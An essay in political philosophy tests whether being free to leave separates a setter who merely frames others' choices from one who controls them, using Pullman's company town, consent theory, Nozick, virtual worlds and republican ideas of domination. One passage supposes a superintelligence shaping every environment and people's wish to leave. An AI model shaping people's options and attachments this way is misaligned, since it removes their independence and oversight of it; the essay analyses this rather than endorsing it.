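# Whether being able to leave separates a framing environment from a controlling one

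## What the test claims

The exit test is a criterion for telling when someone who sets the conditions under which other people act also controls what those people do. According to the test, this happens only if those people cannot leave. The question arises wherever one party designs a setting in which others act. A legislature taxes petrol, and drivers decide whether a trip is worth the price. A video game designer decides which doors open and how high a character can jump, and the player decides what to do within those limits. Neither the legislature nor the designer has to tell anyone what to do, but their choices heavily influence what people do. Whether that influence amounts to control is an old problem in political philosophy, and asking whether people can leave is one of the oldest ways of addressing it.

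### A town with one owner

Suppose one woman owns all the land and buildings in a town. She sets the rents and lease terms, decides which shops may open and where, and writes the rules on noise, drink and public meetings. She gives no one orders, and nobody has to take a particular job, buy a particular product or attend any event. Residents choose freely among the options the town offers, but she decides what those options are. Does she control the residents, or has she only built them a place to live?

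In the early 1880s the Pullman Palace Car Company, which built and ran railway sleeping cars, built a town roughly like the one in the example, some ten miles from Chicago. By September 1884 it had 8,203 residents. The economist Richard Ely spent ten days there and described the town in *Pullman* (1885). He liked much of what he saw. The streets were clean, even the humblest flats had water and gas, and about seven residents in a thousand died each year, compared with fifteen in the rest of the district. But the company and a land association under the same management owned all the land and buildings. They allowed shops in only two buildings and a bar only in the hotel, and they could end any tenancy on ten days' notice without giving a reason. The town had no newspaper, and in ten days of asking, Ely found no resident who would criticise it in print under his own name. He wrote that the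 company's power "can be avoided only by emigration", and he called the arrangement "benevolent, well wishing feudalism".

One episode in Ely's account suggests how an owner might get a result without ordering it. A Baptist clergyman with a large congregation spoke out for a poor family after their eviction. His members then left one by one, and no Baptist congregation could survive in Pullman afterwards. Ely does not report that anyone told the members to leave. People who could lose their homes on ten days' notice would hardly need to be told, but Ely does not prove that they left out of fear of the company.

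Pullman differs from the example in an important way because the company employed about three-quarters of the town's workers and so gave them orders at work. The owner in the example employs nobody, so any hold she has over the residents comes from the housing, the shops and the rules.

### Setters, frames and ways out

The owner is a *setter*, someone who fixes the conditions under which others act. A setter can also be a company or a state. The owner has made a *frame* if the residents pursue their own ends within those conditions and she does not direct what they do. *Control* is the setter's power to use the conditions to bring about what the people inside do. A setter can have this power without using it. An owner who could silence a critic by ending his lease has some control over what he says in public, even if she never ends a lease.

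A frame may or may not involve control. If the owner plants elms along the main street, more people will walk there, but few would say that she controls where they walk. If she can make tenants stay silent about evictions to keep their homes, that looks much more like control. Much of what a setter does falls between these two cases, and control plausibly comes in degrees, which is a problem for any test with a yes-or-no answer.

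*Exit* means leaving an environment and escaping the setter's authority over it. A resident who complains about the shops or stops buying from them has not exited. If the woman who owns the town also owns the next one, a resident who moves there has exited, because the first town's leases and rules no longer bind him, but she still sets the conditions where he lives. *Full exit* means reaching a place where the same setter does not fix the conditions. Pullman's residents could find such a place nearby. The company allowed one bar in the town, and Ely counted thirty in Kensington, on its outskirts.

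A person's *outside option* is the best life or arrangement he could have after leaving a setter, and it may be poor even where full exit is easy. Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) illustrates this with a deliberately provocative picture of the modern workplace as a small communist dictatorship. Its subjects are free to emigrate, but the vast majority can realistically move only to one of many other dictatorships of the same kind. Someone who makes that move achieves full exit, because a different ruler sets the conditions in the new place, but he gains very little from it.

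How good the outside option is also depends on who is leaving. Ely guessed that rents in Pullman were about three-fifths of Chicago's. Ten years later, a federal commission found them 20 to 25 per cent higher than rents for similar accommodation in Chicago and the surrounding towns, leaving aside Pullman's beauty and sanitation. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, and rents may have changed in between. Still, a tenant who valued the town's beauty and sanitation would have lost more by moving out than one who only wanted shelter, and the commission remarked that fine surroundings have little money value to people short of bread.

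In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman describes two ways people can respond when a firm, an organisation or a state is getting worse. They can leave, which he calls *exit*, or they can stay and try to change it by complaint, protest or vote, which he calls *voice*. Those in charge can learn from departures that something is wrong, and they may also learn from complaints what it is. In the owner's town, a resident who petitions for a second bar is using voice, and one who moves to Kensington for its thirty bars is using exit.

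### Two claims under one name

The Pullman company used something close to the exit test as a defence in 1894. It had cut wages by about a quarter on average since the previous September without lowering its rents, and its workers had gone on strike. *The Strike at Pullman* (1894) gives the case that its president, George Pullman, and its second vice-president, Wickes, put to the federal commission. Pullman testified that the company was "simply and only" a landlord to the people who lived in its houses. They could shop where they chose, in Chicago or in the small towns nearby. Only a third of the shop employees were its tenants, while 563 owned their homes and another 560 lived outside the town. He said he had kept the town small on purpose so that workers could buy houses within reach of it.

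Pullman did not hide that he wanted the town to affect how people lived. He had sold no land inside it because sales would have let in the bad influences he meant to keep away from the workers and their children. His defence amounts to saying that nobody had to live there.

In *The Pullman Strike*, the United States Strike Commission described the claim that workers could live elsewhere as "not entirely tenable". People supposed that the company would favour its own tenants when work was slack, so the fear of losing work kept them in Pullman as long as the company had empty dwellings. The two sides disagreed about whether the workers could leave, but neither questioned that it mattered.

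The exchange runs together two claims that can fail separately:

1. Whoever can leave is not controlled.
2. Whoever cannot leave is controlled.

The slogan "control only when one cannot leave" expresses only the first claim, that being unable to leave is necessary for control. It implies that a person who can leave is not controlled, but it doesn't settle whether the setter controls everyone who cannot leave or only some of them. A test that sorts every case into control or no control also needs the second claim, that being unable to leave is sufficient for control.

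In 1894, Pullman's defence needed only the first claim, that people who can leave are not under control, and the premise that his tenants could leave. The United States Strike Commission replied that they could not readily leave. This rebuts the defence but does not show that the tenants were controlled. Showing control requires either the second claim or other evidence. The commission also found that conditions in the town let the management fix wages and rents absolutely and repress the sort of independence that leads to unions and strikes. Because this finding concerns what the conditions enabled the company to do, it would count as evidence of control even for someone who rejected the exit test entirely.

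The case for the first claim is that a setter who pushes too hard loses her people. *The Company Town*, an economic history of such places, reports an argument of this kind by the economist Price Fishback. If miners can move freely among mines, and the mines compete for them, a company that overcharges in its own store will have to make up the difference in wages, so its monopoly in the town gains it little. Price data give this some support. A federal survey of mining districts in 1922 found that stores in two districts of southern West Virginia charged about 9 and 5 per cent more than stores in the nearby city of Charleston, and that elsewhere prices were level with the nearest city's or below them. These margins are modest for customers who were supposedly captive, and part of the gap may reflect the cost of supplying remote places. But a survey of prices can't show that mobility kept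 them down. The argument is also narrower than the first claim, because competition for miners may hold down store prices and still leave every mine owner able to decide what his tenants dare to say about him.

The second claim rests on the idea that a person with nowhere else to go has to take the conditions as he finds them, and a setter who knows this can make a tolerable life depend on meeting almost any demand. This assumes that nothing else restrains the setter, and often something does.

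Everyday cases show where each claim has problems. In the table below, a person is *directed* if someone tells him what to do and can enforce it.

| | Directed | Not directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Can leave** | A call-centre worker reads from her manager's script and is free to resign. | A visitor spends an afternoon in a park that has opening hours and a rule about dogs. |
| **Cannot leave** | A prisoner follows the prison's timetable. | A citizen whom no other country will admit lives under ordinary laws on contracts, traffic and tax. |

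The prisoner and the park visitor fit both claims, but the call-centre worker is a harder case for the first. She could walk out this afternoon, yet between nine and five her manager determines nearly every word she speaks, which looks a lot like control. Someone who holds the first claim has to say it isn't control, presumably because she agreed to it and can stop agreeing at any time.

The case of the citizen counts against the second claim. She can't leave because no other country will give her a visa, but within the law she marries, trades and worships as she pleases. It seems odd to say that the traffic code controls her merely because she can't leave. One can reply that her state might tighten the laws tomorrow and she would have to accept it. This reply is good where nothing stops the state from doing so, but much weaker where courts and voters do.

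The owner's town belongs in the right-hand column because she directs nobody, but its row is open to dispute. Pullman's residents could leave in the sense that no law kept them there. A commentator named Bruno told the Chicago public broadcaster WTTW that they were "free under law" but also captured by the town's social relations. A reader who accepts the second description would move the town down a row.

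Even if the town stays in the top row, next to the park, the first claim is open to doubt. The table sorts cases by whether the setter directs people, because orders are easy to spot, but a setter may control people without giving any. A resident might have the means to move, prefer to stay, and keep quiet about an eviction because he likes his house. The town's conditions would then have shaped what he does about as effectively as an order. The first claim implies that he is not controlled, but it is far from obvious that this is right.

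### The four views and their limiting case

People hold four views about cases like his. The first is the exit test in its plain form, that anyone free to leave is not controlled, whatever the conditions inside. The second keeps that claim but counts someone as free to leave only if he can bear the consequences of leaving. The third rejects the test's other claim, that anyone who cannot leave is controlled, because people who cannot leave may still escape control if they have enough power to change the conditions. On the fourth view, control depends on how the conditions affect people's ability to pursue their own ends, so neither claim is needed and being able to leave is at most evidence.

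In the cases so far, the setter's territory has had an edge, even if some people could not cross it. Kensington, for example, lay outside Pullman. The territory of a *superintelligence*, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task, might have no edge. Suppose that one system shaped every environment on offer, including the towns, jobs, games and countries. People could still move, maybe among more and better places than anyone can choose from now, but the same setter would have fixed the conditions in all of them, so nobody could make a full exit.

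The exit test fails to separate framing from control on either meaning of "leaving". If it means leaving every environment, no one can do it, so the test counts everyone as controlled, in a generous and hands-off world as much as in a prison. If it means only moving from one environment to another, the test counts anyone who can move as uncontrolled, however cunningly their choices have been arranged.

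Such a system might also shape whether anyone wants to leave. Ely noticed a mild version of this in Pullman, where many who left dissatisfied came back because they could not find elsewhere what they had grown used to, which seems to have been mostly clean air and decent houses. A far more capable setter could cultivate much stronger attachments, and people who had them might be able to leave but never think of doing so.

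## The view that anyone free to leave is not controlled

A defender of the exit test can answer the case of the resident who keeps quiet about an eviction because he likes his house. The woman who owns the town can ensure that anyone who lives there keeps quiet, but the resident can still choose to move out and say what he likes. A jailer has more power than that, because his prisoners can't leave. On this view, that is the whole difference between framing and control, and an outsider can check for it without deciding whether the rules are good or whether the residents live well.

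The oldest arguments of this kind are about authority, not control. According to them, a person who could have left but didn't has thereby agreed to obey.

### Staying as a form of agreement

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison after an Athenian jury condemned him to death in 399 BC, and his friend Crito has come to help him escape. Socrates replies, in the passage known as *The Speech of the Laws*, by imagining what the Laws of Athens would say to a man about to run away. They would say that once an Athenian has grown up and seen how the city works, he may take his goods and go to a colony or any other city. If he stays, he "has entered into an implied contract" to do as they command or convince them that they are wrong.

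The Laws then point out that Socrates had seventy years in which to leave Athens. He often praised the governments of Sparta and Crete but moved to neither, and apart from military service he left the city only once, for the games at the Isthmus. At his trial he could have proposed exile as his penalty, and he did not. So, they say, he can't complain that anyone forced, tricked or hurried him into the agreement.

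The freedom to leave is only part of the argument in this speech. The Laws also claim obedience because they are Socrates' parents and educated him, and both claims would still hold if Athens forbade its citizens to leave. He is no longer free to go when the Laws speak, but they argue that he had long enough to leave and chose to stay.

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, and that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it. Few people ever say that they consent, so he needs a kind of consent that can be given tacitly. In section 119 he argues that anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws for as long as he does so, whether he holds land permanently, takes a lodging for a week or merely travels on the highway.

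Land matters so much because, under section 120, a man who joins a commonwealth puts his land under its jurisdiction along with himself, and whoever later inherits or buys the land takes it on those terms. The obligation therefore "begins and ends with the enjoyment" (section 121). An owner who has given only tacit consent may sell his land or give it away, then join another commonwealth or start a new one with others *in vacuis locis*, in any part of the world that they find free and unpossessed. Starting a new one would be full exit in the strictest sense, because nobody has yet fixed any conditions there.

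Locke denies the freedom to leave to anyone who has expressly consented to join a commonwealth. Such a person must remain its subject for good, unless the government collapses or some public act cuts him off. According to section 122, living quietly under a country's laws does not make anyone a member, and only an express promise does. So someone who merely lives there can leave, but a full member can't, because he agreed to join. Locke therefore gives little support to treating consent and the ability to leave as the same thing.

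David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) gives two replies to the idea that staying shows agreement. First, people can consent only where they think the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe their birthplace determines which prince they owe allegiance to, so it would be absurd to attribute to them a choice they deny making. Second, some people have no real chance of leaving. Hume argues that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages does not freely choose to stay in his country. He compares the peasant to a man who was "carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left the ship. Such a man does not freely accept the rule of the ship's master by remaining on board.

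Hume also rejected the idea that people could escape their prince's authority by leaving home to settle empty land. They might dream of recovering their natural freedom, he wrote, but their prince would still claim them as subjects, and most of mankind would think him right. (Ronald Dworkin later objected that an emigrant only exchanges one sovereign for another.) Hume adds that a prince who saw his kingdom emptying might forbid people to leave, and nobody would think he had forfeited their allegiance. If people still owe allegiance when their prince forbids them to leave, their allegiance can't depend on being free to leave.

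### What it takes for silence to count

The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), takes the appeal of consent theory seriously. People think the course of their lives should depend on their own decisions, and they don't decide where they are born. But he thinks a person has to give consent intentionally and voluntarily, like a promise.

Simmons doesn't deny that silence can be consent. Suppose a chairman announces at the end of a board meeting that everyone must attend another one next Tuesday at eight. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have agreed to come. According to Simmons, their silence has this effect because the situation meets roughly five conditions:

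1. The members are aware of what is happening and know that their consent is in question.
2. They have a definite period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
3. They can tell when that period ends.
4. The accepted way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person who objects.

A short online account, *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, repeats Simmons's example of a chairman who violates the last two conditions for tacit consent. Anyone who wants to object to the chairman's plan must first cut off their own arm at the elbow.

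Residence does badly on this list because nobody tells an eighteen-year-old that the period for objections has opened, or when it will close, and the only accepted way to object is to emigrate. Simmons also thinks that the residence theory makes every government legitimate, including the worst. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau needed a sign of consent that every citizen of some states could have given, but they found one that every citizen of every state gives.

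The theory still has defenders, among them Harry Beran and Michael Otsuka. In *Consent by Residence* (2019), Stephen Puryear first addresses the requirement that consent be intentional. He once read a sign outside a port terminal in Barbados saying that anyone who entered consented to a search. He went in only to reach the streets of Bridgetown, yet it seems clear that he consented. He also adapts a case from Michael Huemer in which a host announces that guests who stay past ten agree to pay a cleaning charge. A guest who hears this but loses track of time in conversation still owes the money, even though she never formed an intention to stay. Puryear thinks that remaining in a country is like remaining at the party.

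On knowledge, he answers that a person can consent without realising it, so long as others could reasonably expect her to know that she is consenting. Simmons himself later conceded, similarly, that a diner who orders a meal without knowing that restaurants charge has to pay if he should have known.

These examples do show that consent needs less intention than Simmons first claimed. They support consent by residence less well, because the terminal had a sign and the host made an announcement, while states rarely give such notice. The dispute is largely about whether adults ought to know without notice that staying amounts to accepting the state's authority.

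Puryear's answer on voluntariness defends consent by residence, but it is awkward for the exit test because it makes the ability to leave irrelevant to that consent. He holds that staying can be voluntary even for someone who could not have left, provided that free action doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, and most philosophers accept that it doesn't. Locke gives a well-known example in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has been longing to see. He wakes and stays willingly, although he couldn't have got out. Hume's passenger also came aboard asleep, and he may be in the same position if he likes the ship.

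Two other defences of tacit consent weaken its link to residence. Michael Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads tacit consent as lawyers might, as a reasonable presumption that a person really does consent, which contrary evidence can overturn. Matej Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops residence altogether and treats tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. On either account, a resident could presumably refuse consent without leaving, by making her refusal plain enough.

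### Whose place it is

Another objection applies even if leaving is easy. A father can tell his grown son to follow the rules of the house or move out, because it is the father's house. If a stranger walked in and told the family the same thing, nobody would say that they had accepted his rules by staying. Aaron Ross Powell, writing for Libertarianism.org, thinks that consent through staying is the father's "under my roof" argument. Treating a citizen's staying as acceptance assumes that the state already has a right to set terms for people who live there, which is the right that the citizen's consent was supposed to explain.

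Puryear's examples have the same gap, because in both cases someone already has a right to set terms. The authorities in Barbados run the terminal, and the host lives in the house.

Locke answers that earlier owners put their land under the state's jurisdiction when they joined it. Where this happened, the state is somewhat like a landlord, and a newcomer has to take the land with its conditions attached. But Hume thought that nearly every existing government began in conquest or usurpation, and the historical record mostly supports him. The objection is therefore strong against states but much weaker against private setters. The Pullman company and its land association did own the town, and a games company owns or rents the machines its game runs on.

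### Worlds that anyone may leave

In Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks what arrangements would last if everyone could leave. He doesn't infer agreement from staying. In his thought experiment, you can create any world you like, with any inhabitants you like. Every rational inhabitant has the same power, so anyone who dislikes your world can leave for one they create, whose inhabitants can leave in turn. Nozick calls a world an *association* if all its rational inhabitants may leave for any other association they can imagine, and an *east-berlin* if some of them are not permitted to emigrate to some of those associations. An association is *stable* if its members choose to remain.

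You couldn't set up a stable association with yourself as absolute monarch, living off everyone else, because the others would be better off in an association without you and would leave to form one. More generally, an association isn't stable if every member of some smaller group within it would be better off in an association of that group alone, since those people would secede. This stability condition is close to what game theorists call the *core*, the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on by going off on their own.

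Competition does the rest. An association A will admit a newcomer only if its members do at least as well with him as without him, counting what they give up to get him:

$$U_A(\text{admitting him}) \geq U_A(\text{excluding him})$$

Nobody can take from an association something its members value more than his presence. If one association offers him much less than his presence is worth to them, another will offer more. Nozick concludes that each person receives his marginal contribution, the difference his presence makes to the others, unless everyone in that world accepts some other principle of division. He calls the argument intuitive and overly simple, and he soon relaxes it, because someone can benefit greatly from living among other people without their giving up anything. He also admits that his conditions don't guarantee a stable group of finite size. If a community's total benefit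 grew with the square of its membership and the members shared it equally, people would keep leaving each community for a larger one.

This is a much better case for the first claim than anything in the *Crito*, but it mainly limits how badly a setter can treat people. Let V be how well a person would do in the best world open to him, and U(c) how well he does under conditions c. If leaving is no burden, he stays only when U(c) is at least V. When every imaginable association is available, V is high and no setter can exploit him for long. But many different conditions may pass that test, and people may behave quite differently under them. One community's founder may have everyone up at dawn to pray, while another's has them up to row. If both communities are pleasant enough, neither loses anyone, and each founder has settled how the members spend their mornings.

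Nozick notes that the creator of a world could imagine people whose strongest wish is to live in the creator's world as abject slaves. They would never leave, because they would think nowhere else was better. He therefore rules out any world from which it logically follows that its inhabitants most want to live there, and any world whose creator knows that its history will cause them to want this. The model's result holds only if the creator cannot design the inhabitants' wants.

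In the actual world the model becomes what Nozick calls a *framework for utopia*, a society of many communities that people may join if the members will have them and leave when they wish. A central authority keeps the communities from invading one another and enforces the right to leave. A community may restrict which books circulate and what sexual conduct is allowed, and it may make its members share their incomes equally with no opting out. Nozick thinks a nation may not impose such things, because people in a small, face-to-face community can't avoid being confronted with what they find offensive, and because a community's members can own its land jointly while a nation's citizens don't.

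He admits that "If you don't like it here, leave" has less force than "don't join", because someone who has spent years in a place and made friends there will find it hard to go when the rules change. He proposes that people entering a community have a contract requiring it to compensate them if it departs from an agreed structure, so that they can use the money to move. He does not settle whether a member may leave after the community has paid for his education on the understanding that he would use it there, or whether a member may leave before being punished.

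Nozick also believes that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. That person would then have agreed to a situation he could not leave, as Locke thought full members of a commonwealth had.

### Not judging how others live

The test is also attractive because it requires so little of the person applying it. Chandran Kukathas takes full advantage of this in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), where he pictures a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy of authority. Andrew Norton (2021), reviewing the book in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that Kukathas would give groups no special rights but would let them run themselves illiberally, with members free to leave if they don't like it. Many liberals would instead give minority groups special rights to protect their culture, but require them to respect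 liberal rights among their own members.

Kukathas defends this view partly by arguing against the idea that a good life has to be an examined one. His example, in Norton's retelling, is a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia. The man knows little of the world beyond his district and may be in no position to evaluate his beliefs. But he is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that it may even be in the man's interest to shield himself from challenges to his view of the world.

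Under the exit test, the fisherman is not controlled if he is free to leave, whatever an outsider thinks of his religion. If control depended instead on how far he had thought through his way of life, someone would have to examine him and might well decide he had not thought about it enough. Avoiding that examination is a real advantage, because outsiders are often bad judges of lives unlike their own, and an authority with the power to correct every group whose members seemed insufficiently free would itself be a powerful setter.

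The drawback is that asking only whether someone may leave does not distinguish a fisherman who insulates himself from one whose neighbours make sure he never hears of anything else, though their positions differ. Nozick is stricter, since he thinks somebody must make sure children learn what alternatives exist. Elvio Baccarini and Julija Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's concern for conscience but think a right not to be coerced when leaving is too little without the capabilities to use it. Susan Moller Okin raised a similar worry about girls in traditional groups.

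### Gods whose worshippers can leave

Online games come closer than any country to meeting Nozick's conditions. Players can usually stop whenever they like, and other virtual worlds compete for them. The people who run these worlds have more power inside them than any monarch has had. Burke's *Play of State* (2004) describes developers as the state of their worlds, and the lawyer Peter Jenkins compared one such world to a company town.

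In *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments* (2006), Richard Bartle rejects that picture. Bartle, who co-wrote the first virtual world, MUD1, later described the paper in a blog post, *Papers Uploaded* (2012), as a rejoinder to people who think these games should be democracies. His main distinction is between making laws, which people can disobey in the hope of getting away with it, and making physics, which they cannot disobey. A government that dislikes theft has to forbid it and then catch the thieves, whereas a developer can write the code so that nobody can pick up someone else's object.

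Bartle concludes that players can't depose whoever controls the physics, the way the governed can depose a government, and that these gods can't give up their powers as governments can. The people running LambdaMOO, an early virtual world, tried to hand control to the players and become their servants. The experiment failed, and Bartle thinks the root cause was that the power they handed over was illusory, since the developers still had to choose whether to carry out the players' requests. He adds that developers stand outside the world they have made, whereas a government comes from the population it governs.

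None of these steps depends on whether players can leave. Bartle discusses leaving separately, as a power that players have and ordinary mortals lack. Players can switch to another world, leaving the gods of the old one with no worshippers. In a note he calls this right of exit "the only hard reason why developers need ever listen to players", with everything else depending on the gods' emotions and ethics. So he treats exit as a check on the developers' power but never says that it removes that power. He writes that developers rule their worlds and routinely punish players without trial, exile them and restrict their speech.

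Someone who holds the first claim can accept all of this. The developer decides what a character can do, but can at most ensure that the person at the keyboard either plays by the rules or logs off. That seems right about a player who doesn't much mind which game he plays.

The view is less convincing for a player who has spent years on a character and would hate to lose it. In March 2005 the managers of World of Warcraft permanently suspended more than a thousand accounts for collecting the game's gold to sell for real money. That penalty could frighten players who were free to leave, because the penalty was expulsion. Much of the Pullman company's hold over its tenants also came from its power to evict them at short notice. The exit test checks whether a person can leave, but being able to leave does not protect him if he fears that the setter will expel him.

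### What survives without consent

Even if the critics are right that hardly anyone consents to anything by living somewhere, it might still be true that anyone free to leave is not controlled, because consent and the absence of control are different things. A traveller crossing a country by train may have agreed to very little, but its rulers have hardly any control over him if he can get off at the next border. A patient who agrees to an anaesthetic has consented fully, and the surgeon controls what happens to her for the next two hours.

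Most of the objections to consent by residence therefore don't count against the first claim. Whether someone intended to agree matters to whether he owes obedience, but neither his intention nor the setter's title to the place affects what the setter can make him do. A swindler who collects rent on houses he doesn't own has no right to set terms, and he still can't keep a tenant who is happy to move. Both consent and the first claim depend on what the tenant knows. For consent, he should know that staying counts as agreeing, while for the first claim he has to know that he may leave, since someone who wrongly believes he can't leave is about as easy to hold as someone who really can't. Hume's subjects, who think that birth binds them to their prince, may be in that position.

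The view is right that a setter can't get a person to put up with much if he knows he can leave and would lose little by it. If she makes her demands a condition of staying, he can decline them by leaving. This protection is worth having even for people who never agreed to her rules, and it requires no opinion about how they live.

Hume's other reply does apply here, because the passenger on the ship can also decline by leaving. The master can ensure only that the passenger either obeys or jumps overboard, and the passenger decides which. If that counts as being free to leave, the first claim implies that the master doesn't control him, which is absurd. If it doesn't count, the reason must be that drowning is too bad a consequence, and then the defender has to say how bad the consequences of leaving must be before someone is no longer free to leave.

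## The view that leaving must be affordable

A school of political philosophers called republicans (unrelated to the American party) think that a setter's power over someone grows with what that person would lose by leaving. On their view, nobody has to settle the hard question of how great the loss must be before someone is no longer free to leave. Hume's passenger would drown if he left the ship, so its master can demand almost anything of him. A landlord has some power over a tenant whose children go to the local school, and a café has almost none over a man who came in for a coffee.

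### The kind master

Republican philosophers think an enslaved man is not free at all even if his master leaves him entirely alone, because the master could start interfering tomorrow. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, the man would be free for as long as he was left alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), the malignant power of the "benevolent" slaver lies in his capacity to interfere, whether or not he is willing to. Philip Pettit, whose books did the most to revive republicanism, says that one person dominates another when he can interfere in some of the other's choices whenever he likes and get away with it. The "benevolent" feudalism that Ely saw in Pullman was an arrangement of this kind.

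In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett makes the idea more measurable. He holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Each of the three conditions (dependence, another person's power, and the arbitrariness of that power) can vary in degree.

The first is *dependence*. Lovett understands this as *exit cost*, which is what a person believes they would lose by leaving. A tenant who wrongly believes that no other town would take him is as dependent as one who is right about it. The second is an *imbalance of power*. If the tenant is the town's only doctor, the owner may need him about as much as he needs her, and then neither has much power over the other. The third is *arbitrariness*. Lovett calls power arbitrary when no effective and generally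 known rules or procedures reliably constrain it, such as an owner's power to end a lease on ten days' notice without giving a reason.

The third condition is the most disputed. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) distinguishes Lovett's reading from two of Pettit's. In his recent work Pettit calls power arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it, and in his early work he called it arbitrary when nothing forces it to track their interests. Suppose the owner publishes a rule that she will evict anyone who criticises her, and a court holds her strictly to it. On Lovett's reading, her power to evict critics looks less arbitrary because the rule constrains it, although her tenants are just as reluctant to criticise her. On both of Pettit's readings, it is still arbitrary. The paper favours his early reading, and this example supports it.

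Counting unused power also risks finding domination everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Keith Dowding's point that, for any person, some group of others could stop him doing what he wants if they got together. Pettit and Christian List reply that a group dominates only if it is organised to act as one agent. On this view, a roomful of students who could drive their professor out don't dominate him unless they have agreed to do it. The difficulty doesn't arise for the owner of a town, because she is one person, but it does for some other setters.

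### What a resident stands to lose

A worked example shows what exit cost measures. Take one resident of the owner's town, and put how well he does on a single scale. His life in the town is worth 100 to him. His outside option is worth 70, and the move itself would cost him 10. If he leaves, he therefore ends up at 60. Writing U for life inside, V for the outside option and m for the cost of moving:

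$$\text{exit cost} = U - (V - m) = 100 - (70 - 10) = 40$$

The owner can make his life worse by up to 40 before he gains anything by leaving. She might use this margin to charge higher rent or to demand obedience. If she makes keeping quiet about evictions a condition of staying, and he would lose 25 in self-respect by doing so, he will keep quiet, because he would still be at 75 inside against 60 outside. His neighbour, who has a job offer in Chicago and few possessions, would lose only 10 by leaving, so the same demand would make her leave.

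The calculation also helps show what people who fear expulsion could lose. Someone the owner evicts loses about as much as someone who leaves, and probably more, because he has only ten days to pack. So a resident who would lose 40 by leaving has at least 40 to fear from the owner, even though he may leave whenever he likes.

Oddly, this measure of exit cost seems to imply that the owner gains more power over the resident by being generous. Suppose she builds a library and plants a park, and life in the town rises to 120. The resident's exit cost then rises from 40 to 60. The table compares this with two other changes.

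| | Life inside | Outside option | Cost of moving | Exit cost | Worst he will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town at first | 100 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| The owner improves the town | 120 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| A town elsewhere improves | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| The owner adds a fee of 20 for leaving | 100 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

This would be a flaw in the measure if exit cost were supposed to show how badly the owner can treat people. The library and the fee both bring exit cost to 60, but after the library she still can't push the resident below 60 without losing him, while after the fee she can push him down to 40. The last column shows how badly he might fare, and by that measure the library has done him no harm.

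But exit cost does measure the largest demand she can make without losing him, and her generosity increases it. Suppose she wants him to inform on his brother, which would make him worse off by 50. Before the library, he would have left rather than do it, since staying would have brought him down to 50. Afterwards, he would be at 70, so he would stay and inform. Generosity does seem to give setters this kind of power. George Pullman wanted his town to affect how people lived, and providing gas, water and clean streets gave him more leverage over residents than a slum would have.

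The effect may be stronger than the arithmetic suggests. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) argues that people judge the cost of leaving a job by how much they would lose as well as by whether they would end up somewhere tolerable. People are loss averse, meaning they mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain. The paper criticises the republican hope that a basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, would free workers from their employers. In Denmark in 2022, a single person on two-thirds of the average wage could expect unemployment insurance to replace 78 per cent of net income two months into unemployment, compared with an average of 65 per cent across the rich countries of the OECD. No plausible basic income would come close to the Danish rate for someone there on a middling salary. A worker who relied on a basic income alone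 would be safe from poverty but might still dread losing his job. In the same way, a resident who has grown used to 120 may be more frightened of dropping to 60 than one who was only ever at 100.

Building libraries isn't wrong, but the owner's generosity is dangerous because she can withdraw it, or attach conditions to it, whenever she pleases. If she gave the park to a trust with its own rules, the resident would still lose it by moving, so his exit cost would be just as high, but she could no longer use the park to keep him quiet. Exit cost therefore measures only Lovett's first condition. A citizen with a good state pension would lose a great deal by emigrating, but if the courts protect the pension, the government can do little to exploit that.

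### A penny to leave the wharf

The fee in the table differs from the other costs because the owner sets it. If she can raise it as high as she likes, she can always make leaving worse for someone than staying, however badly she treats him. So it matters who may charge people for leaving, and how much.

A dispute over a penny brought this question to court. In 1905 the Balmain New Ferry Company carried passengers between Sydney and the suburb of Balmain, and it collected all its fares at turnstiles on the Sydney wharf. The company had posted a notice there that it charged one penny to anyone entering or leaving, whether or not they had travelled. Archibald Robertson, a barrister, paid his penny, went in and found that he had missed the boat. The next was twenty minutes away, so he decided to leave. He refused to pay a second penny and tried to squeeze past the turnstile, but the company's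 men blocked his way. He sued for false imprisonment, and a jury awarded him £100.

He lost on appeal in Australia and again before the Privy Council in London, in *Robinson v Balmain New Ferry* (1910), where his name is misspelt. The judges reasoned that he had entered freely, under a contract to leave by boat. The contract didn't cover leaving the way he came in, so the company could set a reasonable condition for that, and the judges considered a penny quite fair. He could also still leave on the ferry he had paid for.

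Most of the judges' reasoning did not depend on how much the penny was worth to him. The company used force on a man who wanted to leave, over a sum he probably had in his pocket, although a defender of the plain exit test would say that such a trivial cost left him free to go all along. The judges could hardly have called the condition reasonable if the men at the turnstile had recognised him as a rich barrister and asked for £50. It would not have been much better if the company had charged everyone £50 and put up a notice.

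The case suggests that a legitimate price of exit is modest, the same for everyone, and tied to something the setter has a right to collect. The Privy Council did not state this as a general rule, and its reasoning depended heavily on the contract to cross by boat. Still, it fits the republican view fairly well. A court that strikes down unreasonable charges caps m, so the owner can't increase her hold by raising it.

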